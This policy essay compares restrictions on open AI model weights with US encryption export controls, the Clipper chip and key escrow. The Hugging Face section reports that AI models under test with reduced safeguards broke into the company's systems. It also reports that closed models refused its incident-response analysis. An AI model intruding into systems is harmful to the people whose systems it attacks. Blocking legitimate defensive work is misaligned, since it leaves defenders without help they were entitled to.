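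Harmful and useful uses are much harder to separate in cybersecurity. A defender has to find a flaw to fix it, and may write a working exploit to prove that the flaw is serious. The cybersecurity expert Anne Neuberger, quoted by CEPA, a Washington think tank, says the first steps of attacking and defending a network "look exactly the same". When the US government objected in June 2026 to an Anthropic model's ability to find flaws, the security researcher Katie Moussouris said that any fix to the model would make it less useful to defenders, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

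Finding flaws also depends on a general understanding of code, which a model learns from millions of ordinary programs. A developer could filter out every article about hacking and still have a model that notices when a program fails to check a password. Removing the understanding of code too would ruin the model for programmers, who are among its main users. The GRAM experiment included a cybersecurity module, but it did not show that the model could no longer find flaws, only that it got worse at predicting text about cybersecurity. Anthropic concedes that some abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

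### The Hugging Face intrusion

A break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed how safeguards on AI models can hinder defenders. News outlets reported that American closed models had refused to help the company respond and that it had turned to a Chinese open-weight model. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) largely confirms this. Staff wanted to use AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder, and first sent the material to leading models on commercial services. The providers' safeguards, which "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", blocked the requests. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days.

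The disclosure did not name the closed models. In a later report, the company identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they had "refused a large part of that work", according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the intruder was a group of its own closed models, which it was testing with reduced safeguards. A ban on open weights would not have prevented the break-in and could have slowed the response. CAISI had found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits. Similar leniency made the model useful to Hugging Face, although a regulator might count the finding against it.

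This is one case from Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, and the company wrote that it was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It is also weaker evidence against a capability test than against a complete ban. GLM-5.2 was about as good at cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, which was already on general sale, so a limit set at the level of Mythos Preview would have left GLM-5.2 available.

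Providers can recover some of the lost uses by checking who the user is, since the content of a request may not reveal its purpose, but they can do this only for models they host. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme after the incident. Anthropic now has three tiers of verified access. One covers incident response and malware analysis and is open to independent researchers.

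Verification does not help everyone. A company in the middle of a break-in may not have time to apply, and an earlier version of Anthropic's programme required customers to let the provider retain their data. Hugging Face valued running a model locally partly because the stolen credentials in the log never left its systems. It advised other companies to choose a capable model they can run themselves and have it ready before an attack.

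## Encryption export controls and how far the comparison with model weights holds

For several decades the United States restricted exports of encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. Encryption protects bank transfers, medical records and passwords, but it can also hide the plans of criminals and hostile governments. American officials treated most encryption as a weapon until 1996 and lifted most of the restrictions in January 2000. Its broad usefulness appears to have helped end the restrictions, but several other things changed in the same years. Encryption also differs from model weights in ways that matter for policy.

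### From munition to everyday software

After the Second World War almost all encryption was military, and the government put all of it on the US Munitions List, which the State Department ran. This was awkward for companies, according to Diffie and Landau's *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000), because each export needed its own licence, which could take months to get and had to name the final customer. Many manufacturers sold through other companies and did not know who that customer was.

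The Commerce Department's list of dual-use items was much more lenient than the State Department's controls, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Commerce officials had to decide on an application within 120 days, and a rejected applicant could ask a judge to review the decision. The law also required them to consider foreign availability, meaning whether buyers could get something comparable from outside the reach of US rules. The State Department had no deadline, could ignore foreign availability and faced no judicial review.

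These differences mattered little while hardly anyone outside government used encryption. In the 1970s businesses began to link their computers, and the government published a cipher for civilian use, the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried and failed to control this research. *Regulating Contested Reality* (Foley 2019) describes how the agency had more success controlling encryption products, because the export rules already covered them.

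A well-designed cipher is stronger the longer its key, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key, the length DES uses, has 65,536 times as many. In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security agreed on faster export approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits.

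The National Research Council's committee could find no analysis behind the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. Diffie and Landau estimate that in 1992 a personal computer could already crack a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in about a month. In the summer of 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, decrypted a test order to Netscape's online shop in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. A student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) matched this in January 1996 with a single $83,000 computer.

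Officials had a reason to resist even weak encryption with 40-bit keys. An interception system must select messages to record within a fraction of a second, so it cannot spend days cracking each one first. Diffie and Landau argue that if a few per cent of the world's messages had been encrypted this way, the NSA would have found it much harder to pick out the ones it wanted.

The web then brought encryption to ordinary customers, who needed it to send credit card numbers to shops. Netscape offered two versions of its Navigator browser. Anyone in the world could download the first, so Netscape limited it to 40-bit keys. The second could use 128-bit keys but came only in a box sold in the United States and Canada. Most American users chose the download for convenience and so got the weak version, although no law restricted encryption inside the country. Microsoft likewise shipped Windows NT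 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module that American customers could replace but often didn't.

Companies had good commercial reasons to sell the same weaker encryption at home and abroad. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and a second version of a product cost money to market and support. A stronger domestic version would also have shown foreign customers that theirs was inferior.

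Some organizations removed more cryptography from their software than the export rules required. The rules were lenient toward software that only checks a user's identity, but most sites that distributed Kerberos, an identity-checking program, stripped out all its cryptographic code to stay out of trouble. One company told the National Research Council that it had dropped every cryptographic feature from a product, including identity checks, because it expected trouble exporting it.

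The government relaxed the rules in stages. In 1996 President Clinton took most commercial encryption off the Munitions List and put it under the Commerce Department. Diffie and Landau say many people expected little to change, because the officials who handled encryption moved too. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* lists the next steps. The 1996 rules favoured banks, as well as products with a spare key that the authorities could obtain, an idea that had survived the failure of the Clipper chip. In 1998 the government eased exports of 56-bit products generally, and of stronger ones to insurance companies and the foreign subsidiaries of American firms. In September 1999 it announced that, after a technical review, companies could export encryption of any strength to most users, except in countries it accused of supporting terrorism.

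The new rules took effect in January 2000 but kept some controls. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) describes the remaining requirements, which were a review of each product before sale, reports after export, and licences for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armed forces.

### Forecasts of the cost

Several groups estimated what the controls would cost. Most of the estimates came from companies and trade associations that wanted looser rules.

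| Forecast | Period | What it counted | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Software Alliance, 1993 | The present | US companies' revenue at risk | $6–9 billion |
| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995–96 | The year 2000 | Sales of encryption products at risk | $3–6 billion |
| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995–96 | The year 2000 | Sales of the computer systems that go with them | $30–60 billion |
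| Economic Strategy Institute, 1998 | 1998–2002 | Direct and indirect losses | $35–95 billion |

The Computer Systems Policy Project was a group of 13 large American technology companies, including IBM and AT&T. Its estimate for whole systems is ten times its estimate for encryption products because it assumed that a customer who could not get good encryption might buy the entire system elsewhere. The group described the sales at risk as "potential revenue exposure". *Encryption sales ban costs U.S. $60 billion* (DRG, 1996), a mailing list post, relayed a newspaper brief that turned this into a prediction that companies "will lose" up to 30% of $200 billion in sales.

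The Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated the cost of the White House's encryption strategy. The main author called it the first systematic estimate from outside the technology industry, according to Gillogly (1998), *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B*. The estimate included effects beyond the companies' own sales. FreedomWorks' *Three Simple Steps Toward a Sound Encryption Policy* quotes its figure for the cost to consumers in 1999 as between $2.8 billion and $9.8 billion. The upper figure is three and a half times the lower, so the institute was very unsure of this cost.

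The National Research Council's committee could not estimate the affected market to within a factor of 100. It might be only the few hundred million dollars a year spent on specialised security products, or it might be the tens of billions spent on all products that might include encryption. Lotus Notes, a program for sharing work within a company, would not have sold without encryption, but customers bought it to work together, so it is unclear how much of its price to count. Lost sales were also hard to identify. A foreign bank that never asked an American company for a bid might have been avoiding the export rules or might have thought American products too expensive. Even a correct figure for lost sales would overstate the loss to the country, since the programmers and money behind those sales could have produced something else.

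The forecasts can no longer be checked properly. The Computer Systems Policy Project's forecast was for 2000, but the government lifted most of the restrictions in January of that year. The Economic Strategy Institute's forecast covered the five years to 2002, and the old rules applied for only about two of them. The technology crash of 2000 also changed sales far more than any export rule could have.

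Brokat, a German firm, offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. According to a government advisory committee, it won half of the European market for internet banking software in about four years, while encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue. This one case supports the assumption that customers lost over encryption take other business with them. But Brokat became insolvent in 2001, and American companies continued to dominate browsers and operating systems. The more serious fear, that America would lose its lead in software because of the controls, did not come true, though this may be because the government relaxed them in time.

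Estimates of the total value of encryption do not measure the value forgone because of the controls either. The Niskanen Center (2015) cites a government study that valued encryption at between $345 billion and $1.2 trillion as of 2001. Users had much of this value even while the controls were in force, since domestic sales were unrestricted and weak encryption was available abroad. The forgone value was that of the extra protection people would have had without the controls, and no one measured it.

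The National Research Council's committee therefore reached its recommendations without a reliable estimate of the cost. Thirteen of its 16 members had security clearance and saw the classified evidence, and they concluded that the public could debate the policy sensibly without it. The committee advised the government to relax export controls gradually but not eliminate them. It thought that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, and that foreign competitors might displace American companies if the controls were not relaxed. The remaining controls would "buy time" for intelligence agencies to adapt.

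The committee recommended making 56-bit DES easy to export immediately and raising the limit as technology improved. The need to raise it became clear in July 1998, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, cracked a DES message in less than three days with a machine that cost about $250,000.

### A cost that appeared fifteen years later

Some of the damage became known only in 2015. The rules had limited the keys that encrypt messages to 40 bits, and the public keys that browsers and servers use to set up a secure connection to 512 bits. (Public keys need to be longer for the same strength.) Web servers therefore supported a weak "export-grade" mode for foreign customers, and many still had it enabled long after the rules changed.

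In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK, which worked in four steps:

1. An attacker gets between a browser and a server, for instance by running a public wireless network, and asks the server to use its export-grade mode.
2. The browser had asked for strong encryption, but because of a bug it accepts the server's weak public key.
3. The attacker splits the 512-bit number in that key into its two prime factors, which reveals the server's private key.
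4. With the private key, the attacker decrypts the secret that the browser sends, and can then read or alter everything that follows.

A second attack, Logjam, followed in May. It targeted a different method of agreeing on keys, Diffie-Hellman, and exploited a flaw in the connection protocol itself, so it worked on all modern browsers, even those without the FREAK bug. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet for servers open to FREAK, and Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) did the same for Logjam.

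| Share initially vulnerable | FREAK | Logjam |
|---|---|---|
| Secure sites among the million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.4% |
| Secure sites with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 3.4% |

The cryptographer Matthew Green, who helped coordinate the disclosure of FREAK, wrote in *Attack of the week* (2015) that export-grade keys were "by no means as extinct as we thought". A week after FREAK was announced, the websites of the US Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission still accepted them. Logjam also affected 14.8% of the servers that pass email between providers over encrypted connections.

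The attack took less computation because many servers shared the same values. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, the technical paper on Logjam, found that 82% of vulnerable servers used a single set of 512-bit values. After one week of computing on that set, the researchers needed only about a minute to break any connection that used it.

These percentages measure exposure, not theft, since neither survey counted people who had lost data. The export rules were only one cause of this exposure. FREAK also relied on a browser bug and on administrators having left an obsolete setting on for 15 years. After the announcement, many administrators turned it off, and the share of trusted sites open to FREAK fell from 36.7% to 6.5%. Still, the weak mode existed because of the export rules, and forecasts that ended in 2000 or 2002 could not have included the problems it later caused.

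### Why the controls ended

The history of the exemptions is good evidence that breadth of use mattered, because it is much easier to exempt legitimate users one group at a time when there are few groups. While banks were the main civilian customers, officials could let them have encryption of any strength for money transactions and keep the controls on everyone else. Once shops, manufacturers and their suppliers were sending payment details over the internet, officials could no longer clearly separate financial users from the rest. They extended the exemptions to American companies' foreign branches, then to insurers and others, and by 2000 most buyers qualified.

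Most of the restrictions lasted until 2000, although Netscape Navigator and online shops were already spreading in 1995, so encryption's broad usefulness does not by itself explain when the controls were relaxed. Foreign competition, free source code, a court case and lobbying may also have contributed.

The evidence of foreign competition comes largely from a George Washington University survey. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, 22% more than in December 1997. At least 167 of them used ciphers stronger than DES. The researchers gathered information by asking on mailing lists, reading trade publications and searching the web. According to the university's own page on the *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products*, the work arguably led to changes in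 the export rules.

But a count of products shows little about how good they were or who used them. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition that opposed the controls, partly funded the survey. Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign products about equal to American ones on average, but the Cato Institute, which also opposed the controls, reported that the Commerce Department thought American encryption was better on the whole. The National Research Council's committee had read the brochures for some of the foreign products listed in an earlier version of the survey and found basic mistakes, such as a British product that accepted a one-character password.

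In early 1996 the Commerce Department and the NSA had also found no foreign general-purpose software with encryption built in. Foreign companies mostly sold specialised security products, which were less convenient, and the committee concluded that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption. So foreign competition was probably a weak argument against the controls in 1996 and a much better one by 1999. Congress took the argument seriously. A bill before the U.S. Senate in 1999 would have freed strong products for export as soon as equally strong foreign ones were generally available. Foreign competition was also partly tied to breadth of use, since Brokat grew because so many banks wanted to offer their services online.

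Free source code made it easy for determined people to get strong encryption. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, wrote an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy, with keys far longer than the export limit. It spread over the internet, and prosecutors began to investigate him. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed the source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could read, and the government did not challenge it. Diffie and Landau suggest that the book may explain why prosecutors then dropped the case. The Cato Institute cited free code on foreign websites as proof that export controls were "futile". The National Research Council's committee thought that hundreds of thousands of people had the skill to download such programs, but that large companies would still want supported products from established sellers. If so, free code helped dissidents,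 criminals and spies get around the controls long before it affected most businesses.

Some people give most of the credit for the loosening of encryption export controls to *Bernstein v. United States*, in which a mathematician argued that the rules violated his freedom of speech. Harris (2014) makes this claim in *On 40-bit encryption*, but as a personal opinion on a mailing list. A ruling that protected source code would not by itself have let companies export the finished products they wanted to sell.

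Lobbying certainly played a part. Companies told Congress that they were losing market share, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, and New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* describes how industry, privacy groups and technical experts campaigned together. Broad use of encryption helped make this coalition possible, because software companies, banks and civil-liberties groups all had something to lose. We can't tell from a single history how much each cause contributed. Broad commercial use seems to have made the old exemptions unworkable and increased the number of opponents, while foreign products and free code seem to have made it easier for officials to give way.

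### Where the precedent supports releasing weights

The clearest similarity is that export restrictions can also affect users at home. Netscape had to weaken its public download because foreigners could access it, and a developer barred from exporting weights could not post them publicly for Americans either. The effect on weights would be harsher. Netscape could give everyone a weak version and sell a strong one at home, but weights sold only at home would soon be copied and spread abroad.

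Model weights are as easy to copy as encryption software. The National Research Council pointed out that one copy of a program taken abroad could supply any number of others, and that the hostile states of most interest to American intelligence were the least likely to respect software licences. Both points apply to published models. Restricting new releases might still delay the spread of better models, much as the encryption controls slowed the spread of good products without keeping them from major powers.

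Military uses of encryption were also hard to separate from civilian ones. Diffie and Landau observe that a system strong enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer looks the same as one strong enough for a top-secret message, so attempts to separate military from civilian encryption by strength failed. In AI models, harmful and useful cybersecurity capabilities are similarly hard to separate, but some dangerous biological knowledge is easier to remove.

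Because the encryption rules of the 1990s were unclear, programmers deleted even harmless identity checks for fear of the export office. Start-ups, which lacked the lawyers that large companies had to deal with the rules, were the most likely to leave encryption out. Small AI developers might well withhold harmless models in the same way if they cannot tell where a capability limit lies.

### Where the precedent fails

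Model weights have more uses than encryption, but users would not necessarily lose more without them. Encryption has only a few uses: keeping data secret, revealing tampering and confirming identities. It is in so many products because almost all of them need those functions. It also has no substitute, since, as Diffie and Landau put it, encryption is the only mechanism that directly protects information once it has left the hands of both sender and receiver. A general model can do hundreds of different jobs, but for many of them users could switch to hosted access or another open model.

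Encryption is also mainly protective. It can help a criminal hide, but someone still has to commit the crime by other means. A capable model can do part of the work itself, as Zhipu's newest open model does when it builds a complete cyber exploit. Encryption also gives defenders a built-in advantage, because an extra bit in a key adds almost no computation for the user but doubles the attacker's work. Models can help defenders too, but no one has shown that giving the same model to both sides favours defenders nearly as much.

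A weaker model is a much better substitute for a strong one than a weak cipher is for a strong cipher. A weak cipher may fail completely against a thief with a fast computer, and the user notices no difference until it does. A weaker model can still translate a letter or sort complaints as well as before, even if other people have stronger models. A capability limit on open weights could therefore do most users little harm, while a limit on key length left everyone exposed. The harm could be greater in hard programming and in cyber defence, where a company may need a model as good as the attacker's. The National Research Council's advice to regularly raise the threshold also applies to models.

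Far fewer people can produce a leading AI model than can write strong encryption software. A competent programmer can build strong encryption from published mathematics, and *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) notes that some products are free projects with no company behind them. An advanced model, by contrast, takes thousands of chips and months of training. Governments could therefore control who makes new models through the supply of chips, or through agreements among the few countries that have such developers, in a way that was never possible for encryption. This advantage does not help the United States when it acts alone, because Chinese companies already publish most of the capable open models. It also will not last if the cost of training a model of a given ability continues to fall.

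Encryption and model weights may differ most in the harm they can do. Officials feared that encryption would deprive them of intelligence and evidence, and the National Research Council's committee accepted some loss because it expected interception to become harder in any case. Police who cannot read a suspect's messages can still use informants, search a house or question witnesses. In a 1994 report quoted by Foley, an expert panel of the Association for Computing Machinery even thought that communications intelligence was "better than ever" despite the spread of encryption.

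If encryption caused investigators to miss a warning of a terrorist attack, many people could die. But a model that enabled an amateur to make a dangerous virus could contribute directly to a much larger disaster, which investigators could not undo by finding other evidence. The committee could recommend relaxing the controls in steps because it expected officials to have time to observe the effects and adapt. That approach suits models whose likely harms are modest or gradual, but it is much riskier for a model that might cause a catastrophe the first time someone misuses it.

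## The Clipper chip and key escrow

While restricting exports of strong encryption, the US government also tried to influence the encryption Americans used at home. In April 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly but let officials with legal authority decrypt them. The chip relied on key escrow, a system in which someone holds copies of encryption keys so that authorised officials can obtain them. Hosted access to AI models looks like a similar compromise, because it also lets many people use a technology while someone keeps control of it. Unlike Clipper, which had hardly any customers outside the government, hosted models have millions of paying customers.

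In 1992 AT&T announced a $1,000 device that fitted between a telephone's handset and its base and encrypted calls with DES, the government's civilian cipher. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) writes that officials worried criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The NSA hurriedly designed an alternative with key escrow, and AT&T agreed to build that instead and recalled the original devices. In return, the government promised to buy a large number of the new ones.

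According to the National Research Council, Clinton administration officials said they saw three options: do nothing and perhaps lose the ability to wiretap, promote weak encryption and leave everyone's information exposed, or promote strong encryption with escrow. They chose escrow, and the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) presented the plan as a "voluntary program". The White House also directed the Attorney General to buy devices with money from seized assets.

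The officials accepted that careful criminals would use other encryption, but hoped that careless ones would use whatever encryption the shops sold. The plan could therefore work only if Clipper became very common.

### How officials would decrypt a call

*Key Escrowing Today* (Denning and Smid, 1994) has the fullest description of the key escrow programme. Miles Smid managed the programme, and Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist, had reviewed it for the government and publicly supported it.

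The chip encrypted calls with Skipjack, an NSA cipher with 80-bit keys. There are about 17 million times as many possible 80-bit keys as 56-bit keys, the size DES used. The NSA kept the cipher secret so that no one could build a device that used it without escrow. Outside cryptographers with security clearance examined it and found no significant risk of a hidden weakness, but other experts could not check their work.

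The system used three kinds of key:

- The two telephones agreed on a new session key for each call and encrypted the conversation with it.
- Each chip had its own permanent device key.
- Every chip also contained the same family key.

A factory computer generated each device key and split it into two parts. One part was a random string of bits. The computer made the other by comparing that string with the key, writing 1 wherever they differed and 0 wherever they matched. If the key was 1011 and the random part was 0110, for example, the other part was 1101. Comparing the two parts in the same way recovered the key, but someone with only one part could learn nothing about it. One part went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, and the other to the Treasury.

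At the start of each call, the chip sent a block of 128 bits called the law enforcement access field. This contained the session key, encrypted with the device key, together with the chip's serial number and a code for detecting tampering. The chip encrypted the whole field again with the family key. Officials could then decrypt a call in five steps:

1. Investigators with a court order intercept the call and pass it through a special computer, which uses the family key to read the chip's serial number.
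2. They send the serial number to both escrow agents and certify that they have authority for the wiretap. A government lawyer must confirm this.
3. At each agency, two officers open a safe that one person cannot unlock alone, and take that chip's part of the key to the investigators on a disk.
4. The computer combines the two parts into the device key, uses it to decrypt the session key, and uses that to decrypt the call. The device key from one telephone is enough to hear both sides.
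5. The investigators erase the device key when their authority ends, and confirm to both agents that they have done so.

Denning and Smid expected automation to reduce the whole process to two hours.

These precautions made it hard for one corrupt official to steal a key. The legal protections were weaker. The Justice Department's rules set no specific penalties for breaking the procedures, and a violation was not grounds for excluding evidence in court. The National Research Council's committee also pointed out that because a device key never changed, anyone who obtained it improperly could decrypt old recordings as well as new calls.

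### Objections and sales

*Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports that NIST asked for public comments in 1993 and received 320, of which two were favourable. An electronic petition against the chip gathered more than 50,000 signatures. People who comment on technical standards are not typical of the public, but a CNN/Time poll in March 1994 found that 80% of Americans also opposed the chip. Few of them can have known much about it, so the result probably depended on how the pollsters described it.

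Many users did not want the government to hold their keys. Twenty-six large computer firms, including Apple, IBM and AT&T itself, also objected that the chips were expensive, came from only one supplier and might not work with other equipment. Some firms feared that the government would later ban encryption without escrow. The administration said it did not intend to, and the Congressional Research Service concluded that the administration would need a new law to make anyone outside the federal government use Clipper.

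The government let companies export Clipper devices to most buyers, although it restricted other strong encryption. This helped little, because the United States had announced that it could decrypt the calls, and the National Research Council's committee thought foreign governments were very unlikely to buy such telephones.

By early 1996 AT&T had sold between 10,000 and 15,000 of its telephone security devices, including models without Clipper. The Clipper-only model went mainly to government customers. Blaze writes in *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)* that the government was the only major buyer and left most of its devices unopened in storage for more than ten years. Even without escrow, the devices might well have sold poorly, since they cost over $1,000 each and both callers needed one.

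In 1994 Blaze, then at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, showed that people could use the chip's encryption while defeating its escrow feature. NIST (1994) replied that the technology still met its basic aim, and that most Americans had "minimal privacy protection" on the telephone. The National Research Council's committee similarly held that escrowed encryption was safer for users than no encryption, but less safe than the same encryption without escrow.

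### Later proposals for key recovery

In 1995 the government tried again with software. It offered to relax its export limits for programs with keys of up to 64 bits if users deposited the keys with government-certified agents, which could now be private companies. Under the draft rules, a program could not encrypt anything until the user had deposited the key, and could not exchange messages with a program whose escrow feature had been disabled. Critics called this plan and its 1996 successor "Clipper II" and "Clipper III", though officials came to prefer the term "key recovery".

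The plans attracted little support abroad. In 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development declined to endorse key recovery, and the European Commission rejected it, saying it would harm privacy and trade and would probably be ineffective. The same year, eleven cryptographers and security experts wrote that such systems would be less secure, more expensive and harder to use than ordinary encryption. By the end of the decade the US government had abandoned the plans.

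Meanwhile, companies were buying a different kind of key recovery, which let an employer open encrypted files after a worker had left. The National Research Council listed several such products, including Northern Telecom's Entrust. The spare key in these products was for the customer's own use. Clipper's users could not obtain their own keys, and would have had little use for them, because people rarely need to decrypt a phone call after it ends.

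The dispute returned in 2014, when Apple and Google announced that they would encrypt phones by default and the director of the FBI asked Congress to guarantee access. The eleven experts of 1997 and four colleagues replied in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). They noted that many services now discarded each key after use, so that a thief who broke in later could not read old messages. Guaranteed access would require someone to keep a way of reading them. It would also make software more complex, which tends to create security flaws, and whoever held the keys would be a valuable target. The experts also asked which governments should have access when a product is sold worldwide. Without a detailed proposal to examine, they could argue that access would add risk but could not measure how much.

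Blaze had earlier questioned whether the police needed escrow. In 2010, investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps, and it never prevented them from getting the evidence. End-to-end encrypted messaging was still uncommon then, so these figures are weak evidence about the present.

### The British order to Apple

The British government has relied on compulsion instead of persuasion. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, it can issue a technical capability notice, which orders a company to maintain the ability to help investigators. Apple normally holds the keys to its customers' iCloud backups, so it can produce readable data in response to a lawful request. An optional feature, Advanced Data Protection, keeps the keys to most data on the customer's devices, where Apple cannot use them.

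Apple withdrew this feature from Britain in February 2025 after the government served it with a secret encryption notice (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). Apple also challenged the government before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026), a court for national security cases. In August 2025 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand, but the *Financial Times* reported that the government had issued a new order in September. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim after circumstances changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

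On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. The government had argued that even admitting this would damage national security. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and the parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. New British users still could not turn on the feature two days after the ruling, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), and Apple says existing users will have to turn it off to keep their accounts.

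Millions of people already used iCloud, so the British government did not have to persuade anyone to buy a new product. Without Advanced Data Protection, iCloud works much like key escrow with Apple as the key holder. Customers have a reason to accept this, since Apple can help them recover their data if they lose access to their account.

### Why Clipper failed

Technical weakness probably did little to discourage buyers. The public comments and the poll came before Blaze's discovery, though Kehl and colleagues call it the "final death blow". The flaw also weakened police access rather than the caller's privacy, so it gave people who wanted private calls no reason to avoid the chip. It did more damage to the government's case for the programme. Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed even with a sounder design.

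Distrust of the key holders was a more serious obstacle. The two holders, NIST and the Treasury, both answered to the President, and the Treasury also conducted criminal investigations and could run its own wiretaps. Keeping the cipher secret increased the suspicion. But critics still objected when the government later offered to let private companies hold the keys, so distrust of government agencies cannot fully explain their opposition.

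The escrow feature also did not benefit the buyer, only the police. Skipjack was stronger than DES, but DES was good enough for most private calls in 1993. A customer who chose Clipper paid for special hardware and accepted an extra risk.

Clipper probably failed mostly because people could get encryption without escrow. Americans could legally use any encryption within the United States, and programs such as Pretty Good Privacy were free. Blaze notes that encryption software was becoming almost free just as the government asked the industry to adopt expensive chips. People who distrusted the key holders or saw no benefit in escrow could therefore use something else, and Senator Patrick Leahy pointed out in 1994 that criminals could too.

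### Hosted access compared with escrow

Clipper and hosted access both avoid a complete ban by letting everyone use the technology and dealing with harmful uses as they arise. But they give the controlling party very different powers.

| | Clipper telephone | Hosted AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Who keeps control | Two government agencies | The provider |
| What the controller can do | Help officials decrypt calls | Monitor or refuse requests, or end the service |
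| When it can act | After legal authorisation for a wiretap | Whenever its own terms allow |
| What users can do instead | Use other encryption | Run an open-weight model |

The escrow agents could help the police listen to a call but could not block it, so Clipper would not have cut off a company during an emergency. An AI provider can refuse a request before anyone is harmed, but it can also cut off legitimate users, as when commercial providers blocked Hugging Face's requests while the company was investigating a break-in.

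A provider can also act without a court order or the agreement of a second agency. Unless it takes special precautions, it can read everything its customers send. Governments can use this position by demanding stored conversations or by telling the provider whom to serve. The United States did the latter in June 2026, when it required a licence for foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. Hosted AI also puts many more readable copies of data on computers that investigators can reach. Blaze observed in 2011 that investigators seldom needed escrow because such copies of most encrypted data already existed.

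A closer equivalent of Clipper would be a downloadable model with a built-in feature that let officials inspect or disable it. This would be hard to enforce because weights are an ordinary file that users can modify, whereas Clipper relied on a chip designed to resist tampering. A provider that hosts the model avoids this problem by keeping the weights.

Hosted AI models share some of Clipper's technical weaknesses. Users can trick a hosted model into answering a forbidden request, competitors can train their own models on its answers, and thieves may try to steal the weights. A provider's store of conversations is also an attractive target, as the database of Clipper keys would have been. But a provider can fix a flaw for all its customers at once, which a chip maker cannot do for telephones already sold.

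Some users distrust hosted AI models much as people distrusted key escrow. Researchers with confidential health records may be unable to send them to an outside company, and a foreign government may not want to depend on a service that the US government can cut off. For these users, hosted access is a poor substitute for having the weights. Most others seem to accept the provider's control, much as most iCloud customers let Apple hold their encryption keys.

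Unlike key escrow, hosted access benefits the buyer, which is probably the main reason it has sold so well. Customers can use a very capable model without buying the machines to run it, and the provider maintains and improves the model. They are paying for the model and put up with the control that comes with it. These customers may lose little when the weights are kept closed.

The availability of alternatives is the least settled part of the comparison. In 1993 a caller could get adequate encryption without escrow for less money. In 2026 the best open-weight models are still some months behind the best closed ones, and the largest need expensive hardware, so many customers have good reason to stay with a closed provider. If open models catch up, more customers may leave. Many would probably still pay someone to run the model, but they could choose a host with looser rules. An attacker can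 already use such a host or download an open model, so the commercial success of hosted access doesn't prove that it prevents misuse. Hosted access can restrict a dangerous ability only while no open model has it.

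## Export rules that exempt what is widely available

Clipper gave officials little control because buyers could easily get other encryption. Export officials face the same difficulty with many goods, and often relax the rules for things people can already get elsewhere. American law does this in three main ways. It eases control on products that shops sell to the general public, exempts software and information that anyone can download or read, and lets officials lift a control when foreign suppliers offer something comparable. These exemptions now cover most everyday encryption and all published model weights. They depend on how easily people can get an item, with little regard for how useful or dangerous it is.

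### The Cryptography Note

About 40 countries coordinate their export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which keeps a common list of dual-use items that each member enforces under its own law. According to Global Affairs Canada's *Export permits for cryptographic items*, members control encryption because it could threaten national and international security. The list covers most products that keep data secret with keys longer than 56 bits, which today means nearly all of them. An exemption called the Cryptography Note then removes a large share of these products from the list. A product qualifies if it meets four conditions:

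- Shops or websites sell it to the public from stock, without restriction.
- The user cannot easily change its cryptographic functions.
- The user can install it without substantial help from the supplier.
- The exporter will give the authorities details on request, so that they can check the other conditions.

The product must also interest a wide range of people and businesses, and buyers must be able to learn its price and main functions without consulting the seller. Wide interest is the closest the note comes to requiring breadth of use, but it concerns how many potential customers the product has, not what they do with it.

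When Wassenaar members agreed the note in 1998, it covered only encryption with keys of up to 64 bits. They dropped that limit two years later, and the United States followed in *Revisions and Clarifications to Encryption Controls in the Export Administration Regulations* (2002). British officials explain in *Notice to exporters 2018/07* (2018) that a product may still need a licence even if it uses a freely available algorithm such as AES.

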